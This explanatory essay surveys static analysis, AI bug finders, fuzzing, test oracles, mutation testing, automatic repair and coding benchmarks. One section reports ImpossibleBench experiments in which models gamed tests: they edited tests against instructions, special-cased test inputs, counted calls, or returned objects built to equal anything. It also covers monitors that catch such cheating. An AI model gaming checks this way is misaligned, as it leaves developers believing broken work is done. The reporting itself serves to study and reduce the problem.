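In 2002, Coverity began selling an analyser based on university research. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), the company's account of its experience, users tended to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its warnings were false. Coverity aimed for less than 20% and was willing to miss errors to achieve this. If the first few warnings were false, customers often dismissed the whole product. They also tended to call a correct warning false if they didn't understand it, which made sophisticated checks less useful than they had seemed in the laboratory.

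Facebook found that timing could matter as much as accuracy. Its analyser Infer combines abstract interpretation with methods from logic. Facebook says Infer saves its results between runs and re-examines only the changed parts of a program, so it can check a change to a codebase of millions of lines in minutes.

At first, Facebook ran Infer overnight, and the Infer team assigned the warnings to developers. The team believed that fewer than 20% were false, but developers fixed almost none of the reported errors. When Facebook showed warnings during code review instead, developers fixed more than 70%, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019). A developer in the middle of a change still has the code in mind, while a warning about old code has to reach the right person and interrupts other work. However, the two sets of warnings concerned different code, and errors that had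 gone months without causing trouble may have deserved less attention.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, an analyser for Java. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them, but developers fixed only 640. Many of the errors were real but not important enough to fix.

Google's later system, Tricorder, shows warnings during code review, next to the lines they concern. *Tricorder* (2015), by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes it as a platform to which many teams can add their own analysers. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer sees it and takes no positive action, even if the warning is technically correct. Fewer than 10% of the warnings from a check shown in code review should be effective false positives. By 2018, reviewers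 were asking code authors to fix a reported problem more than 5,000 times a day, while developers clicked the "Not useful" button on warnings about 250 times a day. Google has also found evidence that such checks teach developers to avoid some mistakes.

### Memory-safe languages

Developers can ignore a warning, but they can't ship a program that doesn't compile. Rust, the language of the Bun port, prevents many memory errors by tracking which part of the program owns each piece of data and rejecting code that breaks its ownership rules. The compiler also rejects some correct programs, which programmers then have to restructure or place partly in `unsafe` blocks.

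Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory vulnerabilities (memory errors an attacker could use) fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. In 2025, they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, according to Google (2025), which published the figure before the year ended but expected it to change little.

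Google also estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory vulnerabilities per line as Android's C and C++ code. The exact ratio is uncertain because the Rust estimate is based on a single vulnerability in about five million lines, which Google caught before release, and because people have had many more years to find errors in the C and C++ code. But that extra time alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Google reports that Rust changes also spent 25% less time in code review, and that developers had to withdraw them a quarter as often.

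### AI bug finders

Language models can detect errors that no rule describes. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program used in phones, cars and televisions. He notes that AI analysers can spot code that contradicts its own comments, misuses another project's library or violates a network protocol's specification. But the errors they find are still of familiar kinds.

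Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that early attempts to find errors in the Firefox browser with models such as GPT-4, which only read the code, showed promise but produced too many false alarms for large-scale use. The newer systems are agents that can also run the program. An agent examines a file, identifies a possible error, writes an input that should trigger it, and runs the program on that input. If nothing goes wrong, the agent can drop the finding before it reaches a person. Some systems also use fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to make it fail.

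DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. Systems earned points for inputs that made a program fail and more points for patches, and lost points for inaccurate submissions (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The penalty was mild, since a system with 50% accuracy lost only 6% of its score on a challenge.

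Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 that nobody had planted. DARPA gives an average cost of $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one successful submission, which could be just a judgement on an existing warning. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities. This includes the patches but not building the systems. DARPA then paid finalists to use their systems on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

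Big Sleep, an agent from Google's Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, found its first previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, in the database system SQLite. In August 2025, Google announced 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent had found and reproduced each one by itself, and a human expert had checked the reports before Google sent them.

The largest published bug counts come from Anthropic's models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla then tried Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. It found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, of which 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

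Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. The count is reliable because Mozilla had to change its own code for each bug. The severity ratings are less certain, because Mozilla assigns them from the type of failure and generally doesn't test whether an attacker could use the bug. Mozilla still had to fix the bugs, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

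### Thousands of reports and few patches

Anthropic also scans open-source software that it does not maintain. By 2 November 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects, and the projects had patched 629, or about 12%. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false.

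The 94.2% probably doesn't apply to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic sends the ones it considers most serious for review first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

The models also tend to overrate how serious their findings are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% a rating that severe. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted the confirmation rate because Anthropic's public record listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That argument is weaker because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it replaces the entry with an edited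 one.

Early on, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was suspicious that projects had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company withholds details to give people time to install fixes, and that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. It also acknowledges that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

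curl shows what this looks like from the other side. During 2025, its maintainers received so many worthless AI-written reports that they closed their bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reported vulnerabilities, on 1 February 2026. The quality then improved sharply, but by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. A false report costs almost nothing to generate, while a maintainer may need hours to reject it. Good reports take time too, because somebody has to understand the problem and fix it.

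In May, a Mythos scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives that described documented behaviour. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more, as Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes. The acceptance rates differ widely from those of the security firms:

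| Who judged the findings | Date in 2026 | Findings judged | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly security firms, many projects | May | 1,752 | 1,587 (91%) |
| Security firms, many projects | November | 6,376 | 6,009 (94%) |
| curl's maintainers | May | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| curl's maintainers | November | 45 | 5 (11%) |

Much of the gap comes from what counts as a vulnerability. Of the 45 findings in November, 41 (91%) described real faults in the code, but 36 of those were ordinary bugs. Many involved combinations of options that no user is likely to try. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for classifying a bug as a vulnerability, and its code is unusually well tested, which leaves fewer serious errors to find. The same service did find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which the maintainers rated high severity.

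One of the 45 findings was completely wrong, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the other suggested patches were nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to read a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

Stenberg writes that all of curl's key maintainers feel overloaded. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a vulnerability before it is fixed, a risk the maintainers accepted because they saw no other way to keep up.

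## Automated testing

Mozilla's bug-finding agents dropped a suspected error if the program survived the input that should have triggered it. Testing applies the same idea to everything a program does. A test of the web shop's ten percent discount fits on one line:

```
assertEquals(5400, amountDue(6000));
```

The line combines three jobs: choosing an input, here an order of €60; running `amountDue` on it; and judging the output, here by comparing it with 5,400 cents.

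Running tests was the easiest part of testing to automate. Tools such as JUnit run thousands of tests with one command, and many companies have a server that runs them whenever a programmer submits a change. Generating inputs took longer to automate, but a computer can do it without information about what the program is for. Judging outputs is harder because the correct output depends on what the program's owner wants. If the owner decides to take ten percent off a price of 6,000, the code should return 5,400. If the code takes off twenty percent by mistake, it will return 4,800 every time, and nothing in the code shows that this is wrong.

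### Guessing a number or solving for it

Suppose the shop's program still contains code for one old voucher, and that code crashes:

```
if (voucher == 333333333) {
    applyOldVoucher();
}
```

The voucher number has 32 bits, so it has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. A random number has about a 0.00000002% chance of reaching the faulty code. At 1,000 runs per second, random testing would take 50 days on average to reach it. If the input had to match two such numbers at once, random testing would take about 585 million years.

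Coverage-guided fuzzing improves on blind guessing by using the results of earlier runs. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) describes how two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, do this. They change existing inputs at random and record which branches of the program each new input reaches. If an input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, they keep it as a starting point for further changes.

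This doesn't help with the voucher, because a number with three of its four bytes right takes the same branch as a number with none right, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it. If the program compared the voucher one byte at a time, each correct byte would lead to a new branch. A fuzzer that changed one random byte per run would then need about 1,024 runs for each correct byte (four positions times 256 values), or about 4,100 runs for the whole number. Some fuzzers therefore split large comparisons into smaller ones before they start.

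Symbolic execution solves for an input instead of guessing one. The tool runs the program with a symbol, *v*, in place of the voucher number. At the `if`, it follows both branches and records the condition *v* = 333333333 for one and *v* ≠ 333333333 for the other. It then passes the first condition to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas, and the solver returns 333333333. The number is visible in this code, but the solver would also find it if the condition were `3 * voucher + 7 == 1000000006`, which only that number satisfies.

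| Method | Average number of runs | Time at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4.3 billion | 50 days |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing, single comparison | 4.3 billion | 50 days |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing, byte by byte | 4,100 | 4 seconds |
| Symbolic execution | 1, after solving one equation | almost none |

Symbolic execution scales poorly to larger programs because every `if` that depends on the input can double the number of paths. Thirty in a row can produce more than a billion. The solver also fails on some conditions, such as a comparison with a cryptographic hash, which is hard to reverse by design.

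### KLEE and the Coreutils programs

In 2008, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler showed in *KLEE* that symbolic execution could handle real software. They ran their tool, also called KLEE, for about an hour on each of the 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic Unix commands for tasks such as listing, copying and sorting files. The tests it generated executed 84.5% of the lines of code, while the developers' own tests, written over fifteen years, executed 67.7%.

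KLEE also found ten bugs, most of them memory errors that crash the program. Three had been there since at least 1992, including one in `pr`, which prepares text for printing. When `pr` replaces a tab, it divides the current position in the line by the tab width, takes the remainder, and subtracts that from the tab width to get the number of characters to write. The code relied on the remainder never being negative, but backspaces in the text can make the position negative, and in C the remainder can then be negative too. With a tab width of 8 and a position of −7, `pr` writes 8 − (−7) = 15 characters into a space reserved for 8.

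For comparison, Cadar and colleagues tested 15 of the programs with random inputs, for slightly longer than KLEE had taken. Random testing executed less code than the developers' tests did. Generating 44% more random inputs raised average coverage by only 1%, because most of the new inputs repeated what earlier ones had done.

The coverage figures overstate KLEE's lead over the developers, because the developers' tests usually checked that a program's output was right, while KLEE looked only for crashes and similar low-level errors. For example, KLEE's tests would still have passed if `sort` had put every file in the wrong order.

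### OSS-Fuzz and the cost of the next bug

Fuzzing is cruder than symbolic execution but easier to apply to large programs. Google has offered it free to open-source projects since 2016 through its OSS-Fuzz service. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service works. A project's developers write a fuzz target, a small program that passes generated data to their code. Google's computers then build and fuzz the project regularly. When an input triggers a bug, the service files a report, which stays private for 90 days or until the project fixes the bug.

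By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz had helped identify and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to its project page. By that September it was fuzzing 1,311 projects, but only 563 of them had at least ten bugs in the data that Shirai and colleagues collected. Some of the others had only recently joined. For the rest, the researchers suspect poor fuzz targets or faulty settings, since fuzzing a project for a long time almost always finds some bugs.

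Adding computers is an expensive way to find more bugs. Böhme and Falk analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halves the time a fuzzer takes to find the same bugs. But finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, so the computing needed grows exponentially with the number of new bugs.

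A fuzzer finds the easy bugs first, so each new bug usually takes more inputs than the last. If one input in a million triggers a program's first bug, one in two million the second, one in four million the third, and so on, each doubling of the number of inputs finds about one more bug. Finding ten more then takes about a thousand times as many machines. Böhme and Falk give the example of a company that goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five new bugs. After the company fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five.

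The experiment simulated thousands of machines by taking records of ordinary runs and compressing the timings, as if every discovery reached all the machines instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so the computing power needed is probably higher.

The finding applies to one fuzzer working on an unchanging program, but most programs change. Shirai and colleagues cite a study of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs in which around 77% came from recent changes to the code. Many of the bugs OSS-Fuzz continues to find are therefore new mistakes. A better fuzz target can also reach code that the old one would not have reached on any number of machines. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that targets written by language models increased coverage and helped find new vulnerabilities in critical software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic.

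### The oracle problem

A test oracle determines whether a program's output on a test is correct. In the discount test, the oracle is the comparison of the output with 5,400. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers had worked on generating inputs for nearly four decades without solving how to check the outputs. A formal specification can serve as an oracle, but most testers don't have one and must check results by hand, which is impossible when a fuzzer produces a thousand inputs per second.

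Several partial solutions exist, and a sorting function shows what each one can do. Suppose the shop sorts prices from lowest to highest, but a faulty new version of the function drops repeated prices, turning 30, 10, 30 into 10, 30.

The simplest oracle is a crash, which is almost always wrong whatever the program is for. Fuzzers usually add sanitizers, checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory, to catch memory errors that might not otherwise cause a crash. Kilian and Ingram, who work on OSS-Fuzz at Google, say its false positive rate is close to zero. But some bugs don't cause a crash, including the one in the sorting function and one in jsoup, a Java library for web pages, that *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) uses as an example. In jsoup, copying a list of permitted page elements did not produce a fully separate copy, and only a test that checked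 the contents could reveal this.

Another oracle is an older version of the program. If the two versions give different results for the same input, the difference may expose a mistake, but it may also come from an intended change. The comparison also misses any mistake that both versions share. Comparing the program with a different one that does the same job can help catch shared mistakes, and Csmith did this with several compilers. Cadar and colleagues used KLEE to compare 67 Coreutils programs with their counterparts in Busybox, a smaller collection of the same commands, and found wrong results that a search for crashes would have missed.

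A tester can also check general properties of the output without knowing the exact answer. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced a tool that does this for Haskell programs. The programmer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and QuickCheck tries it on 100 random ones. If the rule fails, QuickCheck prints the input that broke it. For sorting, the rules can be the two conditions from the Dafny specification, that the result is in order and that it has the same items as the input, including repeats. But passing 100 tests is much weaker evidence that a program is correct than a proof.

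The table compares these oracles on the version that drops repeated prices and on another that sorts from highest to lowest:

| Oracle | Drops repeated prices | Sorts from highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | missed | missed |
| Comparison with a correct older version | caught | caught |
| Rule: result is in rising order | missed | caught |
| Rule: result has the same items | caught | missed |

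If the owner has since asked to see the most expensive products first, the highest-to-lowest version is correct, and the two "caught" entries in that column are false alarms. No oracle in the table can show that the owner's request has changed, so somebody has to update the rule.

Whether the tests find the fault also depends on the range of inputs. The second rule catches the dropped prices only if a list contains a repeated price. A list of five random whole numbers between −20 and 20 has about a 22% chance of containing a repeat, so 100 tests will almost certainly include one. If the prices are chosen from 100,000 possible amounts, the chance is only about 0.01% per list, and 100 tests will probably miss the fault.

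Claessen and Hughes had a similar problem when they tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those that were out of order. Because long random lists are rarely in order, only 19 of the 100 remaining tests used a list with more than one item. They recommend writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly.

### Testing the tests

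Developers often measure their tests by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. This can be misleading. Here is a corrected version of the shop's discount:

```
int amountDue(int goods) {
    if (goods >= 5000) {
        goods = goods - goods / 10;
    }
    return goods;
}
```

A single test with a €60 order executes every line, but it would also pass if the first comparison were still the faulty `>`. Mutation testing checks whether tests detect such faults. A tool creates slightly changed versions of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If every test passes on a mutant, the tests have a gap.

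| Change to the program | €60 order | €30 order | €50 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/ 10` becomes `/ 5` | caught | missed | caught |
| `5000` becomes `500` | missed | caught | missed |
| `>= 5000` becomes `> 5000` | missed | missed | caught |
| `>= 5000` becomes `> 4999` | missed | missed | missed |

Tests with €60 and €30 orders catch the first two mutants, and adding a €50 order catches the third. No test can catch the last one, called an equivalent mutant, because a whole number is at least 5,000 exactly when it is above 4,999. No tool can identify all equivalent mutants, for much the same reason that no static analyser can find every error without false alarms.

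Mutation testing is based on the assumption that tests which catch small artificial faults, called mutants, will also catch real ones. The method is decades old, but rule-based tools produce large numbers of mutants, many of which have little to do with the mistakes a company worries about.

### Tests that language models write at Meta

Meta has used language models to plant more relevant faults. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, ACH. A model receives the description of an earlier privacy bug and plants a similar fault in another part of the code. If the existing tests still pass, the model writes a new test that should pass on the original code and fail on the faulty version. ACH then runs the test to confirm both results.

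At the end of 2024, Meta applied ACH to 10,795 Android classes (units of code) and obtained 571 tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that kept only tests that increased line coverage would have discarded nearly half of them. The shop's €50 test also adds no line coverage.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests at two events and accepted 73%. Messenger engineers accepted 90% of theirs and WhatsApp engineers 56%, although the WhatsApp group rated its tests at least as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues think the teams may have had different standards. Half of the Messenger tests had also been screened in advance, but engineers still accepted 86% of the unscreened half. The system was meant to produce tests relevant to privacy, but reviewers considered only 36% of the tests relevant. They accepted many of the others because they covered tricky special cases.

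In about a quarter of the 381 mutants that the researchers examined by hand, the model had left the code unchanged and only added a comment saying that it contained a bug. These comments caused errors in the model used to detect equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code. Once the system removed all added comments and discarded mutants identical to the original, the share of equivalent mutants it detected rose from 47% to 96%.

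Models can also improve their tests when told which mutants survived. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that this approach caught about 89% of the mutants in two collections of Java programming exercises. It did better than both a model without this feedback and EvoSuite, an established test generator.

ACH's tests must pass on the current code, so they can reveal only later mistakes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that looks for bugs in a change before it enters the main codebase. It generates "catching tests", which pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Such a failure shows that the code's behaviour has changed, but the programmer may have intended this.

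One version of the system tries to infer the programmer's intention from the code and the title and summary of the change. It lists mistakes a programmer could make in carrying out that intention, plants those faults in the old code and writes tests to catch them. It then runs the tests on the new code. This version found a suspicious difference in 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% for a version that ignored the intention.

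Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 generated tests across all the methods they compared. After rules and language models had filtered out likely false alarms, the team asked 41 engineers whether a change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. About 80% of the messages were false alarms, far above the level at which Coverity's customers began ignoring its warnings. But Meta's engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, since each message contained a simple question about a change they had just made.

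### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Suppose a model misreads the shop owner's request and gives the discount only on orders above €50. If the same model then writes the tests, it may check that an order of exactly €50 costs €50. The test passes and the coverage is complete, but both the code and the test are wrong. If somebody later corrects the code, the test will fail.

When a model writes both the code and its tests, the tests can accept errors in the code, either because the model copies the expected result from the code or because it misreads the request the same way twice. Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests prevents only the copying. Using a different model to write the tests may not prevent the misreading if both models learned from similar text.

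Older test generators such as EvoSuite record what a program currently does and treat it as correct, even when it is faulty. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which language models also tended to write tests that matched a program's actual behaviour instead of its intended behaviour. In one of the cited studies, writing tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. Pass rates and coverage, two common measures of test quality, don't reveal the problem because a test that expects the wrong result can still pass on the faulty code and cover it.

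Giving the model a description of the intended behaviour helps somewhat. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) measured how many faults various tests found in programs that five models wrote, ten times each. Tests found more faults when their expected results were based on the English description, but they were still unreliable, and people had to check the expected results.

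In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five models write test oracles for ten real bugs in a Java library, giving them a business requirement but not the code. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test, which suggests that hiding the code prevents models from copying its behaviour. However, this was a small pilot, and the requirements came from comparing the faulty code with its correction, so they described exactly the behaviour in question. A client's request seldom does that.

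### Passing tests without solving the task

A coding agent can pass correct tests with a program that doesn't do what it's supposed to. If the only test expects a €60 order to come to €54, the agent can write a program that returns 5,400 cents for an input of 6,000 and ignores every other order. Automatic repair tools have the same problem when their patches fit only the available tests.

Ordinary benchmarks can't easily distinguish a program that merely passes the tests from a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this with tasks whose tests no program can pass while following the task description. It adapts short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real projects from SWE-bench. One variant changes an expected result so that it contradicts the description. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, as if the same order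 had to cost both €45 and €50. The models were instructed to follow the description, to stop if the tests were wrong and not to edit the tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short puzzles with one changed expected result. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognised a test's exact input, or that counted the test's calls and gave a different answer on the second. A few returned an object built to count as equal to anything.

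These rates are over a year old and may not apply to current models. More capable models generally cheated more in the experiment, but two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, so capability alone doesn't explain the differences. The findings on the effects of working conditions are probably more useful to developers.

On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all tests, which was impossible. But the rate remained above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed the demand to pass the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

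Allowing GPT-5 to report a faulty task and stop reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them and avoided that loss, but models could still cheat in other ways.

Developers can also have another model look for cheating afterwards. In the experiment, these monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the changes were more complex.

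## Automatic repair and coding agents

A test that exposes a bug can also check a fix. Automatic repair tools change the program, run the tests on each changed version and keep a version that passes, an approach researchers call generate-and-validate repair. Coding agents follow the same principle but generate their changes very differently.

### Random edits that pass the tests

GenProg, the best-known early repair tool, made its changes at random. Suppose the web shop wrongly accepts vouchers that have expired:

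```
int afterVoucher(int goods, Voucher voucher) {
    if (voucher != null) {
        goods = goods - voucher.value;
    }
    return goods;
}
```

The shop has two tests for this code. An order of €60 without a voucher should cost €60, and it does. An order of €30 with an expired €2 voucher should cost €30, but the code charges €28.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) describes how GenProg looks for a fix. GenProg first estimates where the fault is by giving each statement a weight. The weight is 1 if only failing tests execute the statement, 0.1 if passing tests execute it too, and 0 if no test does. Here only the failing test reaches the subtraction, so that line gets 1, while the `if` and the `return` get 0.1 each.

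GenProg then picks a statement at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks the subtraction 83% of the time. With equal probability, it deletes the statement, inserts another one before it or replaces it with another one. It copies any statement it adds from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new code, because programs often already contain the code needed to repair them. GenProg therefore couldn't have changed `>` to `>=` in the shop's discount unless some other line already had the right comparison.

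It starts with 40 such patches and runs each one on the failing tests and a random tenth of the other tests. It keeps the better patches, combines their edits and mutates them again, repeating this until one patch passes every test or it has done ten rounds.

A good repair of the voucher code would check the expiry date, but deleting the subtraction also passes both tests. About 28% of GenProg's first edits would delete it, so at least one of the 40 starting patches would almost certainly do so. With that patch, the shop would ignore even valid vouchers.

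Le Goues and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 real bugs in eight C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters, with a total of 5.1 million lines of code. It found patches that passed the tests for 55 of the bugs. Computing for all 105 attempts cost $403, or $7.32 per success, and successful searches took 1.6 hours on average. When the researchers gave GenProg the lines that human developers had changed and the code they had used, the number of repairs rose to 71.

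Researchers closely compared only two of GenProg's patches with the developers' own fixes. One patch was for a bug in how Python read two-digit years. The developers had fixed it by removing 17 lines of special processing. GenProg removed the same lines but left behind an empty, unused table, so deletion is sometimes the right repair. Robert O'Callahan, a lead engineer at Mozilla, told the researchers that the price of a repair would be "incredibly cheap" if it carried over to his project, but warned that a fix had to be the right one.

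Most of the 55 bug fixes reported for GenProg were incorrect. Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined them in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). For 37 of the bugs, faulty test scripts had accepted patched programs that produced wrong outputs. Some scripts checked only whether the program had ended normally and ignored what it had printed. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the other 18 bugs. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality, and some introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

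The quality of an automatic repair depends on the check that accepts it, and a longer search doesn't help if that check is weak. Long and Rinard examined two later repair tools in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016). They found that the changes a tool could make for a given bug typically included at most one correct patch, while wrong patches that passed every test were often hundreds of times as common.

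Researchers now call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the developers' fix does. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) used this distinction to judge language models, and two of the researchers read every plausible patch. The models' task was easier than GenProg's in one respect, because the researchers specified which method contained the bug.

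Facebook began using automatic repair in its daily work around 2018. SapFix dealt with crashes that automated tests had found in the company's Android apps. It could undo the change that had caused the crash, apply a standard type of fix, or try small mutations as GenProg did. Getafix learned fixes from engineers' earlier changes and suggested similar ones, for example in response to warnings from Infer. An engineer had to approve each tool's patches before they went into the product.

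### A coding agent at work on one bug

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a surrounding program, often called a scaffold or harness. The model writes a command, such as a search or an edit. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The cycle repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or text.

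Suppose the shop's bookkeeper reports a bug. A customer bought two items for €30 each, paid €54 after the ten percent discount and returned one of them. The shop refunded €30, but the customer had paid only €27 for it. An agent might proceed like this:

| Agent's action | Result | Feedback from |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the code for "refund" and reads what it finds | `refundFor` returns the item's full price | text search |
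| Writes a test that expects 2,700 cents | Fails with 3,000, which confirms the bug | test |
| Changes the line to `return amountDue(item);` | Still 3,000, because €30 is too little for the discount | test |
| Changes it to `return item * order.paid / order.goods;` | Rejected, because `order.paid` is a larger type of whole number and the result might not fit | compiler |
| Converts the result to the smaller type | The test passes, but `order.goods` could be zero | test and static analyser |
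| Returns 0 if the order contained only free samples | No warnings, and all the shop's tests pass | all three |
| Submits a pull request | A colleague of the bookkeeper's reviews it | person |

A programmer twenty years ago would have recognized everything in the table except the model and the reviewer. The compiler reports an ordinary type error, and an analyser that tracks intervals can find the possible division by zero. These tools let the agent find two bad edits and an unsafe one within minutes, without asking anyone.

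GenProg used compilers and tests too, but only to score its patches. An agent can also use the content of their messages. Here, the result of 3,000 after the first edit points to the €50 threshold, so the agent avoids it in the next edit, whereas a random search would use only the fact that the patch had failed.

But the agent based its own test on the bookkeeper's figure. The €30 item that the customer kept costs too little to qualify for a discount, so the owner may want to refund only €24. The same tools would also have accepted code and a test for that amount.

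### SWE-bench and its successors

To compare models on work like this, researchers need many bugs and a reliable way to mark the answers. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023, took 2,294 problems from the history of 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code as it was before the developers resolved it. The model does not see the developers' solution or the tests they added with it. A program then runs those tests on the model's code, along with older tests that should still pass. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved about 2% of the problems.

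Some of those problems were impossible or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen them and published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. By the end of 2025, leading models were solving about 80% of these. OpenAI later concluded that even this version no longer gave useful information, because it had design faults and models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. This contamination is hard to avoid with public projects, whose bug fixes anyone can download.

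OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

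The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions, so they reject good solutions. Others check too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete solutions. If the engineers are right about the 249 tasks, only 482 are sound. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those would have to be broken. Many of its solutions to the broken tasks may have been correct, but the tests can't confirm that.

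OpenAI attributes the problem to the source of the tasks. Developers write tests to check their own changes, often after long discussions with colleagues, and have no reason to make the tests fair to someone who solves the task differently. OpenAI therefore wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

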